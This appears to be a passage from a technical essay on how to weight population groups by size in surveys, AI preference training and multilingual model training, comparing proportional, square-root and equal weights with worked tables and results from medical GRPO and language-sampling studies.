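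The table applies three designs to groups A to E. In this example, the developer can ask 10,000 people which of two answers they prefer, and opinion in each group is close to evenly split. The developer weights each group's results by its share of the population to estimate the overall share of people who prefer each answer.

| | Proportional sample | Square-root sample | Equal sample |
|---|---|---|---|
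| People asked in A | 6,400 | 4,444 | 2,000 |
| People asked in B | 2,500 | 2,778 | 2,000 |
| People asked in C | 900 | 1,667 | 2,000 |
| People asked in D, and in E | 100 | 556 | 2,000 |
| Standard error for D (percentage points) | 5.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Standard error for all 100 million | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Weight of a person asked in A, relative to D | 1 | 8 | 64 |

The square-root sample more than halves the error for D and makes the overall estimate only about a tenth less precise. The weights in the last row undo the oversampling, so a developer can recruit in proportion to the square root of group size and still count all 100 million people equally.

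Doing the reverse, recruiting proportionally and then applying square-root weights in the loss, is riskier. Each of D's 100 people then counts 5.6 times as much as in pooled training, and so do their mistakes and peculiarities. A developer who wants to give a small group extra weight therefore has a reason to recruit more of its members first.

Molefe and Clark tested these designs with a sample of 10,000 across the 26 Swiss cantons, whose populations ranged from 15,000 to 1.23 million. When every canton's estimate had equal priority and the national estimate had none, proportional samples produced 2.1 times as much squared error as equal samples. When the national estimate had very high priority, proportional samples were close to the best design. The best power allocation usually did nearly as well as a design found by numerical optimisation, so a simple formula seems safe to use.

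Sampling also has a base-plus-proportional rule. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* describes a mix of equal and proportional samples that Costa, Satorra and Ventura proposed in 2004, partly because proportional samples can leave a small area with fewer than two people. The paper also gives a fuller version of Bankier's formula that assigns larger samples to areas where answers vary more. A developer could ask more people in a group whose members disagree, without giving that group more weight.

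### Senate weights

International school surveys include weights for counting countries equally. Gonzalez explains that the databases for TIMSS, a study of mathematics and science, and PIRLS, a study of reading, include a "senate weight" for each student, and that these weights add up to 500 in every country. In the 2015 data for PISA, the OECD's survey of 15-year-olds, the senate weights add up to 5,000 per country, according to IHSN's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2015* (2019). The total does not affect an average as long as it is the same for every country.

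TIMSS tested 4,791 students in Australia in 2007 and 4,199 in Bahrain, although Australia had about 257,000 students in the relevant population and Bahrain about 10,500. Australia counts almost 25 times as much as Bahrain under the ordinary sampling weights, and the same as Bahrain under senate weights. Gonzalez treats the correct choice as dependent on which average is wanted. Someone who wants the average score of all students should use the sampling weights, and someone who wants the average of the countries' mean scores should use senate weights.

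One use of equal weights is to estimate the difficulty of each test question, so that the largest countries don't dominate the scale used to measure every country. A developer might similarly check a reward model by reporting its average accuracy across groups, counting each group once. That would reveal a model that works only for group A, without committing the developer to equal weights in the objective.

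Gonzalez also shows, apparently by accident, how equal weighting affects tiny categories. In a demonstration of the software, the weights add up to 1,000 for each combination of country and sex. Armenia's data include 27 students with no recorded sex, and the program treats them as a separate group. They receive the same total weight as Armenia's 2,696 boys, so each of them has about 100 times the weight of a boy.

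### A choice between two policies

Suppose the developer has recruited enough people, fitted a reward model for each group and trained two candidate systems, or policies, X and Y. The table shows each group's mean reward from each policy, on a common scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Members (millions) | Policy X | Policy Y | Change from X to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
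| B | 25 | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| C | 9 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| D | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.40 |
| E | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.40 |

X scores higher than Y under proportional weights (0.711 to 0.677), but Y scores higher under square-root weights (0.658 to 0.628) and equal weights (0.63 to 0.46).

If each group's weight is its size raised to a power, the choice switches from X to Y when the exponent falls to about 0.68. The exponents between 0.8 and 0.9 that fit the margins in real elections would therefore still result in X. If the developer instead divides part of the weight equally among the groups and the rest in proportion to size, the choice switches to Y when the equal part reaches about 17%. Base seats make up 19% of the total under the Cambridge Compromise, so using the same percentage here would narrowly result in Y.

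A double majority would approve neither policy. A prefers X and has 64% of the people, but it is only one of five groups. The other four groups prefer Y but have only 36% of the people. The developer would have to name a status quo, such as the system already in use, and that would stay in place.

### Weights as exchange rates

In a training objective, weights act as exchange rates between the groups' rewards. Under square-root weights, a fall of 0.01 in A's mean reward cancels a rise of 0.08 in D's. The rise would have to be 0.64 under proportional weights and 0.01 under equal weights. Penrose–Banzhaf power is the wrong measure of influence here because an optimiser maximises the weighted total, with no quota to meet, so every unit of weight can matter. In a council with square-root votes, by contrast, B's two extra votes over C never change a decision.

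Group weights are meaningful only if the groups' reward scores are in comparable units. If A's reward model spread its scores 1.7 times as widely, square-root weights would select X, because A's loss from Y would appear 1.7 times as large. This can easily happen with separately fitted Bradley–Terry models, where the score gap between two answers depends on how consistently people choose between them. A group that picks one answer 90% of the time gets a gap of 2.2, while a group that picks it 60% of the time gets 0.4. The first group may care more, or its members may agree more with one another.

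One remedy is to rescale each group's rewards so that the worst available policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, but then a group that hardly cares which policy is chosen counts as much as one that cares a great deal. If X and Y were the only policies available, each group would in effect cast one vote, and D's gain of 0.40 would count the same as B's gain of 0.05.

*Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) uses a different remedy in a related problem, choosing one short questionnaire or set of measurements for several populations. It scores each population by the fraction of a constant guess's prediction error that the chosen measurements eliminate. Prediction error is a natural measure of how well a questionnaire works, but it is much harder to find one for how satisfied people are with an assistant's answers.

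A group's weight also doesn't guarantee it a matching share of the decisions. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that rank items by scoring their features. Each type of voter has a preferred list of how much each feature should count, and the usual method averages these lists, weighted by population. If A's list is the exact opposite of the list that all the other groups share, proportional weights give A 64% of the weight, and the resulting rankings never agree with the other 36% of people. Square-root weights reduce A's share to 44.4%, and the rankings then never agree with A.

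Baharav and colleagues instead propose an "angular mean", which averages the directions of the lists by minimising the weighted sum of the squared angles between each list and the chosen rule. In this example, the rankings would then agree with A on 64% of pairs under proportional weights and 44.4% under square-root weights. The researchers prove that the angular mean gives every type of voter at least its share of agreement in the long run, if the items' features are equally likely to point in any direction. On three real datasets, people's preferences were similar enough that the ordinary average also met this standard. The methods differed clearly only after the researchers selected voters who disagreed more.

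### Correcting for the same concern twice

Y also appeals to anyone who wants to help the worst-off, whatever the size of their groups. A power-mean objective expresses that aim directly. With weights that add up to 1, it is

(Σ w_g × R_g^p)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the ordinary weighted average, and lowering p gives more priority to groups with low rewards. With proportional weights, the choice changes from X to Y when p falls below about −0.78. At p = −1, Y scores 0.675 and X scores 0.668. The developer can therefore choose Y for the sake of D and E while giving every person the same weight.

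Using square-root weights as well may correct for the same disadvantage twice. The formula that Lyu and colleagues derive for small changes shows how the two corrections combine. If D's mean reward rises slightly, the gain is worth

(w_D/w_A) × (R_D/R_A)^(p − 1)

times as much as the same rise for A. Under policy X, D's reward is a quarter of A's, so with p = −1 the second factor is 16. With proportional weights, a small gain for a member of D is therefore worth 16 times the same gain for a member of A. Square-root weights multiply this by 8, which makes it 128 times.

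A developer could easily overlook this, because each correction looks moderate by itself. For example, if Y is unavailable, the only alternative to X might be a policy Z that gives every group 0.55. Compared with X, Z makes A and B, who together are 89% of the people, worse off. X scores higher than Z with square-root weights and an ordinary average (0.628 to 0.55), and also with proportional weights and p = −1 (0.668 to 0.55). With both corrections, Z scores higher (0.55 to 0.524).

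Using both can make sense if a group's weight reflects something other than how badly the system serves it, such as how much is at stake for its members. A developer can check by asking whether D would still deserve extra weight if it were as well served as A. If the extra weight is only there because small groups tend to be badly served, the power mean already deals with that, and it does so for large groups too.

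Lyu and colleagues give populations equal weight by default, whatever their size, and then let the user lower p. In their study of COVID-19 in 43 US states, changing p improved predictions for the least-served states by up to 40% with little change in the average. A small state with poor predictions benefits from both the equal weights and a lower p.

Moving the zero point of the reward scale can change how a power mean ranks the options, but not how an ordinary weighted average does. If the developer adds 0.5 to every reward in the table, proportional weights with p = −1 favor X again, by 1.193 to 1.175. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, because the formula uses only the differences between them. Anyone who applies a power mean to these scores must therefore choose a zero, and that choice partly determines how much priority the worst-off receive.

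A minimum reward for every group avoids some of these problems. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, in their model, maximising total welfare subject to such floors is equivalent to giving extra weight only to those who would otherwise fall below them. With a floor of 0.5, Y passes and X fails, because D and E fall below the floor under X. Starting from proportional weights, the same result would take about 4.3 percentage points of extra weight for each of D and E, before rescaling the weights to add up to 1. B and C would get no extra weight, whereas square-root weights raise their shares too. When Wojtowicz and colleagues applied floors to the estimated preferences of 2,387 people who had compared AI answers, nobody fell below the floor, but average welfare declined as the floor rose.

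### Deriving group shares from the comparisons

The methods described so far require the developer to know who belongs to which group. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to do without that information. For each question, they group people by their favourite answer and aim for what they call population-proportional alignment, in which each answer's probability is at least roughly proportional to the size of its group.

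Comparisons of pairs give only an upper limit on how many people have a given favourite. If 60% of people prefer answer a to b and 70% prefer it to c, then a can be the favourite of at most 60%. The method finds this limit for every answer, then divides it by the sum of all the limits to get the probability of giving that answer. If the limits for a, b and c are 60%, 40% and 30%, the probabilities are about 46%, 31% and 23%. A system trained in the standard way, without a penalty for drifting from its starting point, would always give a.

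The limits can be loose. Suppose half of the people rank answer a first, the other half rank answer b first, and everybody ranks answer c second. Every pairwise comparison is then evenly split, so the method gives each answer a third of the probability, although nobody likes c best. Kim and colleagues prove that, with M possible answers, no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share, so this kind of error is unavoidable.

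A further setting, β, moves the system towards the answers with the highest limits. Kim and colleagues tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured how often people would prefer the system's recommendation to a random film, and the lowest ratio between any film's share of recommendations and its share of first places. At β = 0, people preferred the system's film 60% of the time, and the lowest ratio averaged 0.49. With standard preference training, they preferred it 78% of the time, but the lowest ratio was 0, so some films that people ranked first were never recommended. Raising β moved the method's results from those at β = 0 to those of standard preference training.

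They then trained a small, three-billion-parameter language model on the preferences of 1,000 simulated people among ten colours. At β = 0, the lowest ratio was only 0.09 and the win rate against the original model was 62%, compared with 0 and 86% for a standard method. On a larger set of instructions, where a GPT-4.1 model supplied the comparisons and classified the answers, the improvement was clear for groups that preferred different styles (0.50 versus 0.38) but slight for groups that preferred different levels of expertise (0.14 versus 0.13).

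The method also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. In the film test, the average gain was about 0.06 under standard training and less than 0.001 with β = 1.

This implements proportional weighting more faithfully. There seems to be little reason to take the square root of each limit, though it would be simple to do. The groups form anew with every question, so they have no lasting membership or history of losing, and a developer who favoured the smaller ones would be favouring unpopular answers.

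### Choosing whose labels to buy

The method that Ding and colleagues propose applies weights to the collection of data. An AI model first predicts how each person would judge each pair of answers, using a profile of that person. The developer can afford to replace only some of these predictions with the person's own judgement, and the method chooses which. It ranks the possible purchases by a product of three numbers: the expected reduction in error, the person's fixed weight, and

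(U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1),

where U measures how accurately the labels currently represent that person, and a lower ρ favours people with a low U.

This resembles the double correction in the power mean. In the main experiments, members of a target group have twice the normal weight and ρ is −5. A person with a U of 0.77 then gets about 1.8 times the priority of someone with a U of 0.90, and 3.6 times if they also belong to the target group. The target group was a randomly chosen tenth of the people, so its members were not especially likely to need the help. In a real application, a group might have extra weight because the AI model predicts its members badly.

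Doubling the target group's weight shifted more of the budget than one might expect. With ρ = 1, the group received over a third of the purchased labels, and the accuracy of its labels rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, while other people's labels became less accurate. Lowering ρ to −5 returned some of the benefit to the worst-represented people, because each purchase for a member of the target group reduced the priority of the next.

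When human judgements replaced 20% of the predictions, the trained systems recovered 75% to 86% of the average improvement that a complete set of true labels would have brought. Choosing labels at random did worse, as did several existing methods. But the choice of weights made little difference after training. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues compared four combinations of settings, each measure of how well the system predicted people's preferences varied by at most 0.13 percentage points. Choosing labels by this method instead of at random improved the results by at least 0.37 points.

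The experiment's design probably explains much of this. The trained system also receives each person's profile, so it can learn a different answer for each of them. People compete only for labels, and extra labels for one person may improve the system's answers for others. The preferences in these collections were also synthetic. The weights could matter much more in a system that must give everyone the same answer, because that would force a choice like the one between X and Y.

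## What happened when small groups were weighted up in training

Some developers already weight groups by their size raised to an exponent between 0 and 1, usually to make a system work better for small groups. Medical researchers have used the square root of group size in training models to diagnose patients, and developers of multilingual models have for years given small languages more than a proportional share of the training. This evidence concerns how well a model serves a group, not how much say the group has over the model's values. For example, whether a mole is cancerous doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and extra weight for older patients should get them more correct diagnoses.

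### A square root in medical training

*EQPO* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2025) modifies GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. Under GRPO, the model writes several diagnoses of the same image, ten here. Each earns a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. GRPO scores each diagnosis by subtracting the average reward for that image and dividing by the standard deviation, then makes the diagnoses with positive scores more likely. An image that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong therefore contributes a training signal of roughly fixed strength, so a group with 100 times as many such images contributes about 100 times as much signal.

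EQPO divides each score by

√N × r̄,

where N is the number of the group's images in the current batch and r̄ is the group's mean reward. If two groups have the same mean reward, a group's N images together send a signal proportional to N/√N, which is √N. Suppose one group has 100 images for every one of the other's. Under GRPO, the small group supplies 1/101 of the signal. Under EQPO it supplies 1/(1 + 10), or 1/11, which is about 9.2 times as much. Each of its images counts 10 times as much as one of the large group's, but the total signal, measured in the large group's units, also grows slightly.

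The mean reward adds a second correction, which raises the share of groups that the model performs badly for. If the model is right 40% of the time for the small group and 80% for the large one, the small group's share rises from 9.1% to 16.7%. The two corrections compound, as square-root weights and a power mean do.

EQPO also divides by the same expression calculated for the image's whole dataset. The two square roots multiply, so a dataset's total signal no longer depends on its size. The largest dataset has about 212,000 chest X-rays and the smallest has 362 lung ultrasounds. In a batch that contains both, their total signals would be equal if they had the same mix of groups and the same mean rewards. The size exponent is therefore 1/2 between groups in a dataset but 0 between datasets, so the figure of 9.2 applies only within a dataset.

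Neither correction helps with an image the model always gets wrong. All ten rewards are 0, so the score is 0, and dividing it by any number leaves it at 0.

### Smaller gaps, with exceptions

Dai and colleagues trained three models on seven public datasets containing about 280,000 images, and grouped patients by age and sex. They compared EQPO with GRPO and four other methods, including Group DRO, which concentrates on whichever group the model currently performs worst on.

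The table shows four of Dai and colleagues' measures. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of illnesses the model finds with the share of its positive diagnoses that are right. The last three columns show the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups in F1, in the percentage of illnesses found, and in the percentage of positive diagnoses that are wrong. They call the last of these predictive parity.

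| Model | Method | Average F1 | F1 gap | Gap in illnesses found | Gap in wrong positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QoQ-Med3-8B | GRPO | 0.301 | 0.092 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| | Group DRO | 0.276 | 0.096 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| | EQPO | 0.302 | 0.053 | 5.5 | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-4B | GRPO | 0.312 | 0.080 | 6.5 | 22.4 |
| | Group DRO | 0.327 | 0.087 | 7.4 | 16.0 |
| | EQPO | 0.322 | 0.072 | 6.7 | 11.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | 0.255 | 0.097 | 9.1 | 11.4 |
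| | Group DRO | 0.259 | 0.065 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| | EQPO | 0.265 | 0.045 | 5.6 | 16.8 |

EQPO had the smallest F1 gap on all three models, and its average F1 was at least as high as GRPO's. On QoQ-Med3-8B the gap fell by 43%. But predictive parity got worse on that model and on Qwen, so the reliability of a positive diagnosis depended more on the patient's group. On MedGemma predictive parity improved, but the gap in illnesses found rose slightly. The figures for QoQ-Med3-8B and MedGemma are averages of four runs without error margins, and some of the smaller differences may be noise.

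The results for individual groups on MedGemma are also mixed. Compared with GRPO, scores rose for 25 of 33 groups, fell for seven and stayed the same for one. In one collection of skin images, F1 rose from 0.222 to 0.309 for patients aged 51 to 75 but fell from 0.262 to 0.186 for those aged 26 to 50. Dai and colleagues describe the losses among younger patients as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 29%. In the mammography dataset, the score for the oldest patients fell by 14%, although EQPO should help small groups like theirs.

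Every group in the chest X-ray dataset gained between 22% and 34%. Extra weight can't explain this, because the dataset supplies three-quarters of the images and EQPO reduces its share of the signal. Rescaling the scores may have improved training in general. Chance may also have contributed, since the chest X-ray test set has only 225 images.

Dai and colleagues also tested a version that doesn't use age or sex labels. It sorts images into clusters by how often the model gets them right and treats each cluster as a group. On MedGemma, this version raised average F1 to 0.351, 12.5% above GRPO, but the F1 gap widened from 0.080 to 0.107. The abstract reports the 12.5% gain alongside a 27% improvement in predictive parity over Group DRO, but the 27% improvement came from the version with labels, and neither version achieved both.

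In this unlabelled version, group size probably matters less than difficulty. When the researchers ran it on QoQ-Med3-8B, one cluster of skin images had an average multiplier of 2.113 and the other had 0.001, a ratio of about 2,000. A batch has 512 images, so the square root of size can explain a ratio of at most about 23. The rest must come from differences in mean reward.

### Why the square root and not equal weights

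Dividing by N instead of √N would give every group in a dataset the same total signal. Dai and colleagues tried this on QoQ-Med3-8B and found that the multipliers ranged over several orders of magnitude and made training numerically unstable. Average F1 fell from 0.302 to 0.272, which was below the GRPO score, and the gap in false positives grew to 29.6 points.

Even so, this version did better than the square root on five of the 11 measures. Accuracy rose from 78.7% to 79.4%, and the accuracy gap between groups shrank from 9.3 points to 8.0. The instability may also have had an avoidable cause. If the researchers divided by N for the dataset as well as for the group, large datasets would have contributed less training signal in total than small ones, which goes beyond equal weighting.

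The square root was therefore a practical compromise between helping small groups and keeping training stable. It is unrelated to Penrose's calculation of a voter's chance of breaking a tie. The comparison included only the exponents 1, 1/2 and 0, so 0.4 or 0.7 might have worked better.

### How often a model reads each language

There is more evidence from language models, because their developers have to decide how often to draw training text from each language. If a language supplies a share p of the available text, a common rule is to draw from it with probability proportional to p^α. Developers call this temperature sampling, with temperature 1/α. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) use an exponent of 0.3 in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* and credit it to earlier models including XLM-R, a 2019 model that covered 100 languages. Another common choice is 0.7.

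Suppose five languages have 64, 25, 9, 1 and 1 billion words of text, and a model is trained on 100 billion words. With an exponent of 0.7, each of the two smallest languages makes up 2.9% of the training text instead of 1%, and the largest makes up 53% instead of 64%. With an exponent of 0.3, the two smallest make up 10% each and the largest 35%. Training then goes through all the text in the two smallest languages ten times, but uses only a little more than half of the text in the largest.

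Size here means the amount of text, not the number of speakers. If one language has ten times as many speakers as another but a tenth of the text, an exponent of 0.3 gives the first language half as much weight as the second, or a twentieth as much per speaker. A rule that is degressive in the amount of text can therefore still favour the language with fewer speakers.

### What the large languages lose

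*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes how the Gamayun Team built a small model for 12 languages, with a focus on Russian. To choose a sampling rule, the team trained test models on nearly 50 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from Wikipedia. The table shows each model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Exponent | English | Russian | French | German | Arabic | Bulgarian | Low-resource language |
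|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (proportional) | 7.37 | 5.68 | 6.52 | 7.77 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 3.86 |
| 0.7 | 7.47 | 5.86 | 6.63 | 7.82 | 6.05 | 6.30 | 3.55 |
| 0.3 | 8.42 | 6.01 | 6.78 | 8.34 | 5.88 | 5.92 | 3.22 |

Lowering the exponent helped the three languages with less text and hurt the four with more. At 0.3, perplexity fell by 17% for the low-resource language and rose by 14% for English. At 0.7, it fell about half as much for the low-resource language and rose a tenth as much for English, but the rise for Russian was still more than half of what it had been at 0.3. The team also tried UniMax, a rule that limits how many times a small language's text is repeated and divides the remaining training equally. It did worse than proportional sampling for every language except Arabic.

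The team went back to proportional sampling because it cared most about English and Russian. A developer who cared equally about all seven languages could instead choose 0.7 from the same table, since average perplexity across the seven is lowest there.

Weighting up small languages can also make a model worse at mid-sized ones. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100 billion tokens, always 40% English, and increased the number of languages from 25 to 400. When they sampled the other languages proportionally, loss stayed about the same for English and for the languages already included. With an exponent of about 0.3, perplexity rose as languages were added, by about 3% for English and by up to about 10% for other languages. Because English's share was fixed, most of the text removed to make room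 for the added languages came from the next-largest languages.

When Foroutan and colleagues kept the amount of text in the original languages constant, the losses were smaller. They attribute the remaining losses to the model's limited capacity and to the poor quality of much of the text in small languages, which the model trains on more often when the exponent is low.

One of their results is harder to explain. With 25 languages, the model scored 50% on English benchmarks under proportional sampling but 43% with the lower exponent, although both versions were trained on the same amount of English. The researchers suggest that English performance benefits from text in related languages such as German and French. But the two versions predicted English text almost equally well, so this can hardly be the whole explanation.

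### Capacity and repeated text

Dag and colleagues measured how much a larger capacity reduces the harm from adding languages. They compared ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, in which each mixture-of-experts layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, but uses only one at a time, so capacity grows with little extra computation. Expanding from 12 languages to 200 made predictions worse for the original 12, even though the amount of training text in each of them stayed the same. With 32 experts, this decline was 83% smaller than in an ordinary model.

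In a representative case, researchers added capacity and brought average performance back to its earlier level, but many of the original languages were still worse off. A developer who checks only the average could miss these losses.

Rereading the same text also brings diminishing returns. Dag and colleagues assume that a language with U tokens of unique text, which the model reads once and then R more times, is worth

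U + (U/r)(1 − e^(−rR))

tokens of fresh text, where r measures how quickly repetition loses its value. If r were 0.2, reading a text ten times would be worth about five readings of fresh text. When the researchers tested their formula on a larger model with a longer training run, allowing for repetition nearly halved its prediction error. The earlier version had gone most wrong on languages that the model read far more often than their supply of text justified.

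A low exponent therefore helps the smallest languages less and less, while the larger ones keep losing just as much training time. Extra votes for a small state don't lose their effect in this way, though the smallest state may gain little satisfaction from them.

### Changing the exponent during training

Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *MMBERT*, lowered the exponent in stages to limit repetition. They trained their model, which classifies and retrieves text, first on 60 languages with an exponent of 0.7, then on 110 with 0.5, and finally on 1,833 with 0.3. The last stage used about 100 billion of some 3 trillion tokens. The smallest languages therefore got a more equal share of the training data for a short time, after the model had learned from related languages, and the developers could avoid repeating text in those languages more than about five times.

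The last stage added Tigrinya and Faroese, among other languages. On questions in these two languages, the model's F1 was 12 points higher for Tigrinya and 15 points higher for Faroese than after a final stage of only 110 languages. This shows that a late and brief introduction can work, but the experiment did not compare the falling exponent with a fixed one.

The Gamayun Team succeeded with the opposite order, starting with 37% English and later raising the share to about 70%. On English tests, the resulting model matched one trained on over 70% English from the start, and it did better in other languages. Foroutan and colleagues found that introducing languages in stages changed how a model learned but not how well it ended up predicting the non-English languages. The evidence so far does not favour any one schedule, and the experiments are hard to compare because the quality of the text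 differed at each stage.

### When equal weights helped every size of language

In speech recognition, equal weighting sometimes helps the larger languages too. For *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues trained a system at Meta to transcribe more than 1,600 languages. They used one exponent to set how much each collection of recordings counted and another for the languages within it. The table shows the percentage of characters that test models got wrong under three of the seven settings the researchers tried. The middle columns group languages by hours of transcribed speech.

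| Exponents (collections, languages) | Over 50 hours | 10 to 50 hours | Under 10 hours | Average of six collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 6.75 | 8.09 | 26.40 | 16.63 |
| 0.5, 0.25 | 6.54 | 7.86 | 23.09 | 14.45 |
| 0, 0 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 21.14 | 14.55 |

With both exponents at 0, every collection counted equally, and so did every language within a collection. This setting had the lowest error for all three sizes of language and in all 15 language groupings the researchers examined. In training, what a model learns from one language can improve its performance in another. Changing the weights in political representation seldom benefits every group. When US courts equalised state legislative districts, the main effect was to move money from some counties to others.

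Keren and colleagues nevertheless chose exponents of 0.5 and 0.25. One collection largely determines any average across languages because it covers more than 1,000 of them, but it contains a narrow range of recordings. Equal weights did very well on that collection but worse than the chosen setting on two others with noisier audio. The researchers had reason to worry about relying on the narrow collection, because a model trained only on it got 36% of characters wrong on a separate set of recordings, compared with 21% for a model also trained on several other collections. Neither model had trained on that set.

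In this case, equal weights perform best when results are averaged over languages, but the chosen setting performs narrowly better when they are averaged over collections. How to judge the Gamayun results also depends on which languages matter most. Developers can measure how an exponent affects each group, but they need another set of weights to decide which result is best overall. In all these projects, developers chose exponents for performance, stability or robustness, and none derived an exponent from a principle of fair influence.

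### Alternatives to weighting by size

A developer can also weight each language by how badly the model currently handles it. Nguyen, Gaschi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Online Language Adaptive Sampling for Better Distributed Cross-lingual Gains*, where they trained models to represent sentences with the same meaning similarly across languages. They repeatedly measured the error for each language and drew more examples from those with high errors, while still sampling the others occasionally.

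On XLM-R, adjusting the sampling in response to measured errors improved average performance by about two-thirds of a point over equal sampling, and it did better in 64% of the comparisons for individual languages and tasks. On the larger Gemma 2 model, the average gain was similar, but the method did better in only 51% of comparisons, hardly more than chance. Choosing 40 linguistically diverse languages in advance worked better on that model. The method seems promising, but so far its advantage over equal weights is small and depends on the model.

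Keren and colleagues also tested separate models for small languages. They trained copies of the shared system further, each on one of 11 languages with 6 to 10 hours of recordings. Every copy made fewer errors in its language than the shared model of the same size and type. For one language, the error rate of the smallest model fell from 44% to 19%. Training a copy of that size took about an hour on 32 processors. Speakers of other languages lost nothing, because the shared system stayed as it was.
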